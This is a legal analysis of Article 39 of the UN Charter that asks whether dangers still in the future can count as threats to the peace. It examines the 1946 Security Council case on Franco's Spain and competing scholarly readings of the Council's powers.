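# Future and Uncertain Dangers as Threats to the Peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter

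## What must the Security Council decide before it can use its binding powers?

The Security Council is the United Nations organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Much of what the Council produces is advice that governments are free to reject, but it can also order every member state to stop trading with a country, and it can authorize military force. The rules are in the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organization in 1945.

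Before the Security Council can use its coercive powers, Article 39 requires it to "determine the existence" of an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or, at the least, a threat to the peace. Lawyers call this finding a determination. The Council then recommends or decides on measures "to maintain or restore international peace and security". A threat to the peace is the lowest of the three conditions, and the Charter does not define it, as de la Serna Galván (2011) points out in *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)*. Article 39 also does not deal directly with dangers that are still years off or may never arrive. Governments have had to face that problem with unfinished weapons programmes and, more recently, with advanced artificial intelligence.

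### What a determination opens

Article 39 is the first article of Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on enforcement. The Security Council's binding powers are in the articles that follow.

Under Article 40 the Council may call for provisional measures, usually a ceasefire, to keep a situation from getting worse without deciding anyone's rights. In July 1948 the Council determined that the situation in Palestine was a threat to the peace and ordered a ceasefire under Article 40. The Charter does not specify whether the Council must make such a determination before it acts under this article. The international lawyers Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, think it must, and that the drafters intended this. They also list cases that don't fit this view easily, including the ceasefire demands of 1965 (India and Pakistan) and 1967 (Israel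 and its neighbours), where the Council used none of the terms in Article 39.

Under Article 41, the Council can impose sanctions and take other measures short of armed force. The drafters gave examples, such as cutting economic relations, transport links or diplomatic ties, but left the list open. The Council has used the article to impose arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions, and to set up the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

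Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be" mean that it does not have to try sanctions first. The drafters therefore let the Council act on a prediction, at least about whether sanctions will work. In practice the Council authorizes others to use force, because the UN has no army. States never concluded the agreements that were supposed to supply one.

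The Council is legally required to make an Article 39 determination before it can use either sanctions or force. The UN Secretariat's guide to Council practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, states this plainly, and de la Serna Galván and Wood and Sthoeger agree. A determination also allows the Council to act on matters inside a country. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That exception is a large part of why a determination matters when the concern is a factory or laboratory on a government's own soil.

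A determination needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. Any one of the five permanent members can therefore block it. This power is called the veto, though the Charter does not use the word, and permanent members still use it. The *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, records eight vetoes on seven draft resolutions in 2024 and four vetoes in 2025.

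### "Existence" and "likely to endanger"

Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, has a lower threshold than Chapter VII. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that "might lead to international friction", to determine whether its continuation is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". This is explicitly a forecast, and a loose one, since the Council can begin investigating before a dispute exists.

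Under Chapter VI, the Council can recommend terms of settlement or a procedure, such as mediation or a case before the International Court of Justice, but it cannot impose sanctions. A Council member that is a party to the dispute must also abstain from the vote, which Chapter VII does not require.

The drafters used the phrase "likely to endanger" to describe future dangers in three articles of Chapter VI, but in Article 39 they wrote "existence" instead. The natural inference is that a danger still developing belongs under Chapter VI, where the Council can inquire and advise, and that the Council cannot use coercion until the threat exists.

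That inference runs into trouble fairly quickly. A threat is by its nature about something that has not happened yet, so the "existence" of a threat is the present existence of a danger of future harm. Article 1 of the Charter, on the purposes of the UN, also has a line about collective measures for the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". If the Council may use its strongest measures only against threats that already exist, it is not obvious how it could use them to prevent one. (A possible reply is that prevention is the job of Chapter VI and removal the job of Chapter VII, though nothing in Article 1 divides the work that way.)

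Governments may disagree about whether the same facts amount to a situation likely to endanger peace or an existing threat to it. The Council may send investigators and make recommendations in the first case, but it may order sanctions or authorize military action only in the second. The Charter has no category between the two and no test for telling them apart. That is why the Council already struggled with the problem in 1946, when it considered Franco's Spain, and why lawyers still disagree about how concrete and how near a danger has to be.

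The International Court of Justice concluded in 1971, in an advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, that the Security Council can make binding decisions outside Chapter VII. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Court reasoned that if this covered only enforcement measures, the article would be superfluous, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those measures binding. In the early 1970s, France and the United Kingdom took roughly the opposite view, that only Chapter VII decisions bind. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) reviews six decades of practice and agrees with the Court. However, it still treats sanctions and the authorization of force as reserved to Chapter VII, and the meaning of "threat" matters most for those powers.

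### How to read a resolution

Anyone asking whether the Council has ever treated a future danger as a threat to the peace must rely on its resolutions, which are often deliberately vague. A resolution opens with a preamble that gives reasons, followed by numbered paragraphs that contain the decisions.

The clearest sign that the Council has found a threat under Article 39 is an express determination. The Council usually writes "threat to international peace and security" where Article 39 has "threat to the peace", and readers generally treat the phrases as equivalent. In resolution 2817 of 11 March 2026, for example, the Council determined that Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan were a serious threat to international peace and security, according to Security Council Report's running list, *UN Security Council Resolutions*.

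The formula "acting under Chapter VII" is weaker evidence. The Council did not use it in its first two decades. It seems to have first appeared in April 1968, in a draft by Algeria, Ethiopia, India, Pakistan and Senegal on Southern Rhodesia, a British colony where a white minority government had declared independence. The compromise text, resolution 253, kept the phrase, and later drafters copied it. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013), the Council referred to Chapter VII in 10 of its 37 resolutions in 1990 and in 32 of 53 in 2012.

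The Council sometimes invokes Chapter VII mainly to apply pressure. In 2006 it did so in a resolution on Sudan to make requests of the UN Secretary-General, who would have had to comply anyway. Invoking Chapter VII also does not make every paragraph that follows an order. "Decides" signals an obligation, "urges" does not, and "calls upon" may or may not. In April 1966 the Council used "calls upon" to authorize force to stop oil from reaching Southern Rhodesia.

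When the Council cites only one article, it usually does so to reassure some governments. By citing Article 41, it tells them that the measures are sanctions and that nobody may treat the text as permission to attack. The Council did this as early as December 1966, when it imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia under Articles 39 and 41, leaving out Article 42 and therefore force. Russia and China were among those who pressed for this precision in the resolutions on North Korea and Iran in the 2000s. But a citation of Article 41 shows only the type of measure the Council chose, not what it found to be a threat or whether it recorded any finding at all.

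The Council sometimes omits either an express determination or a reference to Chapter VII. In 2006 it determined that the situation in Lebanon was a threat to international peace and security but did not mention Chapter VII, because Lebanon had asked it not to. In 2011 it imposed sanctions on Libya under Chapter VII in resolution 1970 without any express determination. In resolution 1973, the following month, the Council wrote that the situation "continues to constitute" a threat, although it had not called it one in resolution 1970.

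In a case like resolution 1970, the Council must have thought that it had made a determination, if only implicitly, because sanctions require one. That is enough to make the sanctions lawful, and Security Council Report accepts that an explicit determination is not essential. But an implicit determination is much less useful as a precedent, because it does not identify the fact that the Council regarded as the threat. Readers need to know that fact when the danger is partly in the future. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court advised looking at a resolution's wording together with the debates, the Charter articles cited and the surrounding circumstances. This helps only up to a point, because members who could not agree on a word in the text have often explained their votes in incompatible ways too, and only the Council has the authority to settle what a resolution means.

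### What "future threat" can mean

Suppose a government is building a nerve gas factory. The walls are up and the reaction vessels are on order, but nobody has made any nerve gas yet. A diplomat who calls this a future threat may mean that the weapon does not exist yet. The diplomat is then making a largely industrial prediction, that the builders will finish the factory, the process will work and someone will fill the shells.

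Three years later, the factory is running and thousands of filled shells are stored in a bunker, none of them fired. The diplomat may still speak of a future threat, but the weapons already exist. Only their use lies in the future, and the prediction is about what the government intends. "Prospective threat" is a convenient term for both the building site and the bunker because in neither case has the harm happened, but at the building site the means of doing harm don't exist yet either.

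The diplomat may also mean that the harm is uncertain. The factory may be for pesticide, the money may run out, or the government may want the shells only to deter an invasion. A probabilistic threat is a danger that may or may not come about, and any finding about it rests on an estimate of likelihood. That likelihood has no fixed connection with how far construction has got. There could be a lot of doubt even when the bunker is full, if the shells are purely a deterrent, and quite little when the factory is half-built, if the government has announced what it is for and whom it will attack. People can easily slide from "not yet" to "not certain" in an argument, which causes a good deal of confusion.

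The Secretariat's guide also lists "potential or generic threats" among those the Council has identified, such as terrorist acts, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the trade in small arms. None of these was hypothetical when the Council named it, so "potential" here seems to mean that the danger is general, with no single country as its source. Wood and Sthoeger's *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* (2022) defends determinations of that kind as consistent with the wording of Article 39. However, the Council can accept that a general danger is a threat to the peace without accepting that a danger that does not exist yet can be one.

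A danger cannot be ruled out as a threat to the peace merely because the harm lies in the future, since every threat concerns future harm. Few people would deny that an army massing on a border can be a threat to the peace, even though it has not hurt anyone. Once it crosses, the Council probably has a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it and no longer needs to find a threat. The question to settle is which facts must already exist when the Council makes its decision.

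In the case of the nerve gas factory, several different facts might constitute the threat. If the threat requires a usable weapon, the Council has to wait until one exists. If a weapons programme is enough, perhaps together with evidence of what the government intends to do, the Council can act while the factory is being built, and the quality of that evidence becomes the main issue. The relevant fact may also be another state's reaction. If a neighbouring country has seen the building site and is moving bombers into position to destroy it, there is an immediate danger of war, and the Council could determine that a threat to the peace exists without making any prediction about nerve gas.

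## Did the Council treat a potential danger as a threat in the Spanish case of 1946?

In April 1946, when the Security Council was three months old, Poland asked it to act against the government of General Francisco Franco in Spain. Franco had won the Spanish civil war in 1939 with German and Italian help, and had favoured Germany and Italy in the Second World War without formally joining it. The UN's members had already declared Spain unfit for membership while Franco remained in power, and no government on the Council wanted to defend him. The Council's members disagreed mostly about whether, as a matter of law, a regime that might become dangerous was already a threat to the peace under Article 39.

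### Poland's charges and the atomic claim

Oscar Lange, the Polish delegate, made the complaint on 9 April in the Polish Embassy's *Letter from the Polish Ambassador to the Secretary General* (1946). France had closed its border with Spain at the end of February, and Lange wrote that Franco had ordered troops to the border a day later. He also wrote that Spain was sheltering Nazi war criminals and money, and that German scientists there were working on new means of warfare. At this stage Poland invoked only Articles 34 and 35. Article 35 lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council.

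Eight days later Lange asked for much more, in a speech that the New Zealand newspaper *Greymouth Evening Star* reported under the headline *Warsaw Indictment* (1946). He said that about 250,000 Spanish soldiers were in the frontier zone and 450,000 further inland, and asked whether the Council had to wait until the two sides opened fire. He also said that Spain had six uranium mines. He was vague about whether anyone was using the uranium for atomic research, saying that there was "some indication that at least an effort is being made" and that some of the governments at the table perhaps knew more than they had disclosed.

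Lange's draft resolution declared that Franco's regime had "led to international friction and endangered international peace and security". It invoked Articles 39 and 41 to call on every UN member to break off diplomatic relations with Spain. The draft relied on Chapter VII powers but described the situation in the language of Article 34, a mismatch that later worked against Poland.

The atomic charge came eight months after Hiroshima and had reached the press before Lange spoke. Spain's cabinet called it false and invited an inquiry by UN members that had diplomatic relations with Madrid, according to *Accusations Totally False* (1946), a press report from London. The Spectator's *Sniping at Spain* (1946) summarized a memorandum in which the British government found no evidence of German-assisted atomic experiments at Toledo or anywhere else in Spain, and judged the Spanish army incapable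 of effective aggressive action.

France, Mexico and the Soviet Union supported Poland, making four votes on a Council that then had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision. On 29 April the Council chose to investigate first. It adopted *Security Council resolution 4* (1946) by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The resolution set up a sub-committee of Australia, Brazil, China, France and Poland, chaired by the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt. The sub-committee was to find out whether the situation in Spain had led to international friction and "does endanger international peace and security", and if so what the UN could do about it. The Council did not explicitly ask it whether there was a threat to the peace.

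### What the sub-committee found

The sub-committee worked mainly from documents. It asked governments for information under nine headings and received memoranda from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and others, and from the Spanish republican government in exile. A large batch of captured German papers arrived from Washington when the work was nearly over. The members finished a minute or two before midnight on 31 May, the Council's deadline. Their conclusions are in the UN Security Council's *Rapport du Sous-Comité nommé par le Conseil de Sécurité* (1946), which lawyers know as S/75. A separate memorandum, *Factual findings concerning the Spanish situation* (1946), or S/76, summarizes the information behind them.

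The sub-committee held that Franco shared the guilt for the war, and it quoted letters in which he promised Hitler support and discussed an attack on Gibraltar. Its findings on the present danger were much more mixed. Spain had more men under arms than one would expect of a peaceful country, and activity near the French border suggested that Spain expected a conflict. But the sub-committee added that military dictatorships keep large armies to hold down their own people. It found no clear evidence that France had closed the border because fighting was about to start, although the closure had made relations worse.

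In paragraph 10 of its report, the sub-committee said it could not conclude, from what it knew of the Spanish army's training, equipment and weapons, that Spain was preparing an act of aggression. In paragraph 11, it said that Spain could again become a ready instrument of aggressive war, given the wartime conspiracy with Hitler and Mussolini and the size of the forces Franco still had. The sub-committee saw another potential danger in the existence of two rival Spanish governments, because a new civil war was always possible and other countries might join in.

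One of the nine headings covered uranium production, research into methods of mass destruction and atomic research, but the findings in S/75 do not address any of them. The sub-committee neither endorsed Poland's charge on these matters nor said that Britain had disproved it, and it based none of its legal conclusions on a Spanish atomic bomb.

### "Existing threat" and "potential menace"

The sub-committee began its legal argument by asking whether the situation in Spain justified enforcement under Chapter VII (paragraph 16). It observed that Poland had first complained under Articles 34 and 35 and only later asked for measures under Articles 39 and 41. In its draft, Poland alleged friction and danger to peace, but those are not the conditions for enforcement (paragraph 18). The sub-committee therefore asked whether the evidence would support a determination under Article 39 (paragraph 19).

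In paragraphs 20 and 21, the sub-committee explained why it wanted to be strict. Enforcement can include war, and in its view the Charter's drafters clearly meant the Council to satisfy itself that a threat exists before ordering enforcement. Chapter VII was a very sharp weapon, and the Council had to keep it from becoming blunt and avoid using it in ways that strained the Charter or that it could not repeat in every similar case. The last condition mattered a great deal because many governments in 1946 had large armies and bad records, and a Council that called Spain a threat on those grounds would have struggled to explain why the others were not threats.

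The finding is in paragraph 22. No breach of the peace had occurred, no act of aggression had been proved, and no threat to the peace had been established. The Council therefore could not at that time order any of the measures in Articles 41 and 42.

The sub-committee still thought the Council should act. It found that Spain had already caused friction between states and would almost inevitably cause more (paragraph 24). The situation was therefore likely to endanger peace if it continued, so the Council had the power under Chapter VI, and in the sub-committee's view the duty, to recommend a remedy (paragraphs 27 and 28). Evatt told the Council on 6 June that the Franco regime's activities were not "an existing threat to the peace" under Article 39, but were "a potential menace to international peace and security" and so met Article 34 (UN Security Council, *Quarante-quatrième séance*, 1946).

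There is an oddity in paragraph 30, where the sub-committee set out this conclusion. It wrote that the Council had no jurisdiction to order or authorize enforcement under Articles 40 or 42, and left out Article 41, which it had included in paragraph 22. That may have been a slip by people racing towards midnight. It may also have been convenient, because breaking off diplomatic relations is on Article 41's own list of measures, and the sub-committee was about to recommend exactly that. Its plan was for the Council to send the case to the General Assembly, which would recommend that every member break with Spain unless Franco's regime had gone and political freedom had returned. As a recommendation, this would leave each government free to refuse. (The mention of Article 40 suggests that the sub-committee thought even provisional measures needed a determination, which is also what Wood and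 Sthoeger think.)

By staying in Chapter VI, the sub-committee left itself open to the objection that Spain's choice of government was Spain's business, because the Charter allows intervention in a country's domestic affairs only for enforcement under Chapter VII. Evatt answered that a situation likely to endanger international peace was not a domestic matter, so the exception was not needed. The Spectator disagreed. It thought the phrase "potential menace" meaningless, since it could apply to any regime with forces strong enough to injure a neighbour. That complaint is fair, but it also supports the sub-committee's refusal to let such a loose description open the way to sanctions and war.

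### A difference of kind or of degree?

Four of the five members agreed with the reading of Article 39. Poland accepted the facts and the recommendations but recorded a reservation on the law. (Brazil recorded one too, on the proposal to break off relations.)

Lange's reservation is the earliest full argument for treating potential dangers as threats to the peace. Lange wrote that the Council's job is to prevent as well as to repress, and that nothing in the Charter requires a danger of war within days, weeks or even months. If Article 39 covered only imminent threats, the Council would have been helpless just before Mussolini invaded Ethiopia, or before Hitler dropped the first bombs on Polish cities. Unless the Council dealt with dangers while they were still potential and easy to remove, it might later face ones it could no longer control. Lange also argued that the drafters must have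 had slower dangers in mind, because the measures in Article 41 include cutting postal links and breaking off diplomatic relations, which nobody would use to stop an attack due next week.

Lange's argument from Article 41 is a good one, but it shows only that a threat need not be imminent. A government can openly threaten its neighbours for years without being about to attack, so the argument does not establish, as Lange wanted, that a merely possible danger is enough. The examples of Mussolini and Hitler rely on hindsight, since both did go to war. A Council with the power Lange described would also have used it against governments that would never have attacked anyone, and it could not easily have told at the time which ones would.

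At the meeting of 6 June the Council's president that month, Alexandre Parodi of France, tried to resolve the disagreement. He said that every threat is potential because nobody has carried it out yet. He therefore took the report to mean that the Council should choose between Article 39 and Article 34 according to how imminent the threat was, not that Article 39 excluded potential threats. On these facts, he said, the sub-committee had chosen Article 34. He too brought up Hitler, arguing that if Article 39 applied only when a threat was about to be carried out, the Council could not have used it against the fascist regimes until the last moment, when it would have been too late.

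Evatt replied that this was "substantially correct in both respects". The other respect was Parodi's view that the Council could have acted itself and was sending the case to the Assembly for political reasons. Lange still disagreed about Article 39 but did not press the point, because voting for the recommendations would not commit anyone to the legal arguments.

This exchange weakens the report as authority for a strict rule. Read alone, paragraph 30 seems to divide dangers into existing and potential ones and to reserve enforcement for existing ones. On Parodi's account, which the chairman of the sub-committee publicly accepted, dangers differ only in degree, and the danger from Spain was too low on the scale. Paragraph 22 fits a still more modest reading, that only proof was lacking and better evidence of Spanish preparations would have changed the answer. All three readings give the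 same result for Spain in 1946, but they give different results where there is strong evidence of a grave danger that is still some years away. A strict division would keep the Council out of Chapter VII in that case, while the other two readings would allow it at least to consider acting.

### The vetoes and the end of the case

The Soviet Union thought the recommendations too weak. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that Spain already was a threat to the peace and that the Council should act itself instead of passing the case to the Assembly. On 18 June the Soviet Union vetoed the sub-committee's proposal. The UN library's catalogue entry for the *Report of the Subcommittee on the Spanish question* (1946) attributes the failure of the draft and its amendments to the Soviet vote. The Council then voted down Poland's original draft, and on 26 June the Soviet Union used its veto again on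 the Spanish question. The sub-committee's proposal therefore failed because one permanent member wanted stronger action than the others would support, not because most of the Council rejected its approach.

The Council did agree on resolution 7 (1946), also of 26 June, which it adopted in parts without voting on the whole. It recorded that the investigation had confirmed the facts behind the earlier condemnations of Franco, and it kept Spain under "continuous observation" so that it would be ready to take any measures that became necessary. It cited neither Article 34 nor Article 39, and did not repeat the words "potential menace". On 4 November, on Poland's proposal, it unanimously took Spain off its list of current matters (resolution 10). This allowed the General Assembly to make recommendations on Spain, which it may not do while the Council is dealing with a situation.

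In *Relations of Members of the United Nations with Spain* (1946), adopted on 12 December, the UN General Assembly recommended that all members recall their ambassadors from Madrid. If Spain did not get a government with popular consent within a reasonable time, the Council was to consider "adequate measures", but it never took any. Spain joined the UN in 1955 with Franco still in power.

### How much the precedent is worth

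S/75 is the clearest official statement that a potential danger does not satisfy Article 39, and scholars still cite it for that. Its authority is fairly weak. Four governments endorsed the legal reasoning in a sub-committee, but the Council never voted on it. Even if the Soviet Union had not vetoed the recommendations, members could have said, as Lange did, that they were adopting a course of action and not a theory of the Charter. The Council is also not a court and need not follow its earlier findings. Its later findings on general dangers such as terrorism are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of paragraph 30.

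The report carries more weight on a narrower point. Five governments that all detested Franco, including the one that had brought the complaint, agreed on the facts, and four of them still declined to stretch Article 39 to cover them. They also had an alternative in Chapter VI, which let them respond to a danger without claiming that it had already become a threat. The report's reasoning about sharp weapons and similar cases would apply equally today.

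The case is less useful on weapons that nobody has built. Franco's army and its rifles existed, and the doubt was about what he would do with them. In the nerve gas example, this corresponds to the full bunker rather than the building site. Any German atomic research in Spain would have corresponded to the building site, but there was so little evidence of it that the sub-committee never had to decide whether an unfinished weapon could be a threat to the peace.

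## Does Article 39 require a danger that is concrete and near?

The sub-committee on Spain thought that a potential menace was not enough for Article 39, and some international lawyers still read the article in roughly that way. Others hold that the Security Council may treat anything it likes as a threat to the peace. A third group takes a middle position and accepts dangers that lie some way ahead, as long as they could lead to armed conflict fairly soon. All three groups rely on the same few words of the Charter, and no international court has had to choose between their readings.

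### Leaving the decision to the Council

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen made the classic case for wide discretion in *The Law of the United Nations* (1950). He argued that a threat to the peace was in effect whatever the Council determined to be one, and that the Council had no legal duty to make the finding, however bad the situation. According to Đipalo (2018), in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace*, Kelsen saw at most a moral duty, because the Charter attaches no sanction to a failure to act. John Foster Dulles, who advised the American delegation in the Charter negotiations, called the Council "a law unto itself". Koechler (2018) quotes this remark while arguing that the permanent members stand outside the legal order they enforce.

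On this view, Article 39 does not legally require a danger to be concrete or near, though a Council member may find those considerations persuasive. A danger fifty years off would qualify as a threat to the peace if the Council voted to treat it as one.

The drafting history supports Kelsen's view. At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, the great powers agreed not to define a threat to the peace and to let the Council decide case by case what counts as one. Some governments tried to narrow this discretion at the San Francisco conference the next year. De la Serna Galván, relying on work by the lawyer Valeria Santori, reports that the committee in charge rejected these attempts and left the decision entirely to the Council. Paige (2017), in *Petulant and Contrary*, also concludes that the drafters deliberately left the term undefined after every attempt to define it had failed.

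Drafting history is only secondary evidence, however. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules for reading treaties, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses the drafting papers mainly to confirm the result or clear up an ambiguity. Many of today's UN members were also not at the San Francisco conference, where the Charter was drafted. And having the power to decide something does not make every decision correct. A head teacher may have sole authority to judge whether the weather is too dangerous for lessons, but would still be wrong to close the school on a mild day in June.

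Practice also supports Kelsen's view, at least since the end of the Cold War. Paige counts only seven findings of a threat to the peace between 1946 and 1986, a period with an estimated 73 wars between states. Since then the Council has applied the term to civil wars, refugee movements, terrorism and the overthrow of an elected government. In a detailed 1998 study of these resolutions, Inger Österdahl concluded that the Council could legally do basically anything it wished. Paige examined both resolutions and public debates in 22 case studies and found no definition that the Council as a whole had followed, although each permanent member had a fairly consistent one of its own. Those definitions might help a diplomat predict a vote, but they do not give anyone a legal rule to hold the Council to.

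The drafters presumably wanted flexibility for crises they could not foresee. An opinion article in The National (2026) accepts this but argues that the open wording now causes strain, because in practice the power to define a threat cannot be separated from the interests of the five states with a veto.

Đipalo disputes a different part of Kelsen's view, arguing that the words "shall determine" in Article 39 oblige the Council at least to debate a serious situation and vote on it. Đipalo's main example is Iraq in 2014, when the Islamic State had seized much of the north and west and the Council made no finding about the country. This complaint is a little overstated, since in August 2014 the Council did use Chapter VII to impose sanctions on people linked to the group. The opposite view, that "shall" empowers the Council without obliging it, appears in a standard commentary on the Charter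 edited by Bruno Simma and others.

A very wide definition of a threat is tolerable partly because the Council is free to do nothing, a point neither side dwells on. If the Council had to take up every threat, and remote possibilities counted as threats, it would have an impossible amount to do.

### Armed conflict in the short or medium term

Lawyers who want some limit often derive it from the meaning of "peace". If peace means the absence of armed conflict between states, a threat to the peace is a situation that could lead to such a conflict. Jochen Frowein and Nico Krisch, who wrote on Chapter VII in an earlier edition of the Simma commentary, and Erika de Wet, in a 2004 book on the Council's Chapter VII powers, belong broadly to this tradition. Its usual test is whether the situation has the potential to lead to armed conflict in the short or medium term. War need not be certain or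 imminent, but the test excludes slow developments that might cause a war in a generation.

For the nerve gas factory, the answer would depend on when a war might start, which need not be when the gas is ready. A factory three years from completion, in a country on bad terms with its neighbours, would probably meet the test, but one fifteen years from completion that worried nobody nearby probably would not. The test covers the case of a neighbour about to bomb the building site, which is an advantage because governments do go to war over weapons that their enemies have not finished.

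It also makes a threat easier to find the more aggressively other states react to the factory, so a government that wanted sanctions could help create the grounds for them by threatening to attack. The Council could find that this government is the source of the threat, but if the government were a permanent member, it could veto that finding.

The time limit has no obvious basis in the wording. De la Serna Galván looked up "threat" in general and legal dictionaries and found two main senses, a declared intention to do harm and "an indication of an approaching menace". A government that announces it will attack in ten years has already made a threat in the first sense, so that sense requires no time limit. The second sense requires the menace to be approaching, though it could be approaching slowly. It does not require anyone to intend harm, which would matter for an accident or an epidemic.

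The same point comes up in the law on threats of force, which Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits between states. Roscini (2007), in *Threats of Armed Force and Contemporary International Law*, defines such a threat as an express or implied promise of future unlawful force, which the threatening state can choose whether to carry out. The threat is complete once the state makes it, whether or not an attack follows. Roscini distinguishes this from planning and preparation, which states often keep secret, and stresses that a "threat to the peace" is much broader. A hidden weapons programme would not be a threat of force, because the other side does not know about it, but it could still be a threat to the peace.

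The commentators' test is harder to reconcile with the Council's practice. In January 1992, after the Council's first meeting at the level of heads of state and government, its president issued a statement that instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields had become a threat to peace and security. De la Serna Galván reads this as a move towards a "positive" idea of peace, as more than the absence of war. If peace means that, a threat to it need not involve armed conflict, whether imminent or distant. But the statement is weak authority for coercion, because it was not a resolution and it left these problems to the UN membership as a whole.

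Resolutions carry more weight, and in resolutions 1373 and 1540 the Council treated terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as general threats, without identifying a particular war that might break out. In 1992 it had also determined that the situation in Somalia was a threat, and the German lawyer Christian Tomuschat concluded from this that the Council could address anarchy inside a country even if nothing spilled over the border. Such cases can meet a test of concrete and near danger if civil wars count and terrorism is assumed always to carry a risk of conflict somewhere. But the test then excludes very little, and is more useful for describing the clearest cases than for limiting the others.

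### Keeping Chapters VI and VII apart

The restrictive position rests largely on the difference between the thresholds of Chapters VI and VII. Bernd Martenczuk argued in 1999 that if the Council could classify any situation as a threat, the distinction between the two chapters would become obsolete. Nigel White places "potential threats" in Chapter VI, along with situations likely to endanger or seriously disturb peace. He accepts that a situation can worsen and move from Chapter VI to Chapter VII.

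Coffey's doctoral thesis on the legal handling of Iran's nuclear programme, *Let's Get Into the Legalities* (2016), collects these arguments and some stricter ones. Alexander Orakhelashvili, one of Coffey's supervisors, reads Article 39 as requiring a "real and present" threat that outsiders could confirm from its scale, gravity or nature. James Fry holds that the Council may use Chapter VII only against an actual threat and not preventively. Coffey also requires an actual, existing threat rather than a potential or abstract one. Santori similarly requires a "real, concrete and specific emergency", a standard that de la Serna Galván adopts.

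The best-known statements of this position come from two dissenting judges in the Namibia case of 1971. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice wrote that it was all too easy to present a controversial situation as involving a "latent threat" to peace, even when the threat was too remote to be genuine. André Gros thought that a "distant repercussion" on peace was not enough to turn the Security Council into a world government. Because these are dissents, they show little more than that the concern is respectable.

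Martenczuk is right that an interpreter should not make part of the Charter pointless, but his argument shows only that the two thresholds must differ, not that they must differ in time. A situation "likely to endanger" peace might instead be less probable or less serious than a threat. A grave danger still some years off could then fall under Chapter VII, and a minor one expected next week under Chapter VI.

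Chapter VI would still be useful even if the Council read "threat" very broadly. Members who could not agree on sanctions, or did not want them, could use Chapter VI to send investigators or suggest a mediator without accusing anyone. The drafters also allowed some overlap between Chapters VI and VII, because Article 39 lets the Council answer a threat with recommendations alone.

Much of the disagreement over whether a threat must be "actual" is also about words. Nobody thinks that the harm must already have happened, and commentators who look for potential armed conflict can call a threat actual because that potential already exists. Only Fry's version of the requirement is clearly stricter, and it is too strict, because even measures against an army massing on a border are preventive.

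The Council does sometimes distinguish between a situation likely to endanger peace, under Chapter VI, and a threat to the peace, under Chapter VII. In December 1963 Turkey threatened to invade Cyprus if the rights of Turkish Cypriots were not safe, and sent warships and aircraft towards the north coast. In resolution 186 of March 1964, the Council called the situation "likely to threaten international peace and security". It did not call the situation a threat until July 1974, when Turkish troops landed. Roscini uses the case to show that a threat of force need not count as a threat to the peace.

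The Cyprus case is also hard to reconcile with the view that nearness decides the matter. The danger in 1964 was clearly concrete and near, with a declared intention and ships at sea, yet the Council still used the weaker phrase. It wanted to send peacekeepers with the consent of Cyprus, which required no determination under Article 39, and its members probably chose the wording to fit that plan.

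Specialists can disagree about which words the Council used. According to Roscini, resolution 581 of 1986 treated South African threats against neighbouring countries as a threat to the peace, but Paige's list of seven findings for the same period does not include it.

The Dutch lawyer Pieter Kooijmans, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, offered a more workable version of the restrictive view in 1993. He accepted that the Council was completely free to decide what was a threat, but asked whether sanctions were in the spirit of the Charter if the threat was not actual and peaceful efforts had not been exhausted. This applies the restriction to the Council's response rather than to its finding of a threat, so the Council could recognize a danger early but would still have to justify each step it took against it.

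### Turning the words both ways

The word "existence" gives a restrictive reading of Article 39 its best textual support, because the drafters avoided it in Chapter VI. But the Council determines the existence of a threat, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so the drafters needed a noun that suited all three and may not have been thinking about time. A restrictive reader can reply that breaches and acts of aggression are events one can prove, and that the drafters listed threats beside them because they expected threats to be provable too. That reply is reasonable and supports a demand for present facts, but it does not establish how soon the harm has to follow.

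The Council acts under Article 39 to "maintain or restore" international peace and security. Only a broken peace can be restored, so "maintain" must cover measures taken while peace still holds. The word does not by itself permit the Council to act early, because the two verbs describe the aim of the measures, which the Council can take only after it has made its determination. Even if a threat must already exist, "maintain" still has a purpose, since it covers measures taken before any fighting starts. The phrase "maintenance of international peace and security" also recurs in Chapter VI, where the Council cannot coerce anyone, so it is hard to derive a power of coercion from the word alone.

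The first half of Article 1(1), which refers to the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace", is the most useful text for those who favour early action. The drafters' phrase "effective collective measures" does not easily describe the non-binding recommendations made under Chapter VI, which weakens the argument that prevention belongs to that chapter. In a separate opinion at the International Court in 1962, Sir Percy Spender described keeping the peace by such measures as the Charter's dominant purpose, and wrote that judges should interpret the Charter to give effect to it.

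The second half of Article 1(1), however, supports a more restrictive reading. It covers disputes or situations "which might lead to a breach of the peace", and says the UN is to bring about their settlement "by peaceful means". On that reading, the drafters considered uncertain future dangers in this sentence and chose peaceful means for dealing with them. Moreover, listing something as a UN purpose does not in itself give the Council a power. Promoting human rights is also a UN purpose, but nobody infers from this that the Council may impose sanctions for every violation.

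The Council quoted the first half in resolution 294 of 1971, on Portuguese attacks on Senegal, when it described itself as conscious of its duty to take collective measures for the prevention and removal of threats. Đipalo notes that Orakhelashvili cites the resolution as proof that the Council must act against threats. The resolution is harder to reconcile with his view that the threats must be real and present, unless prevention means stopping an existing threat from turning into a war.

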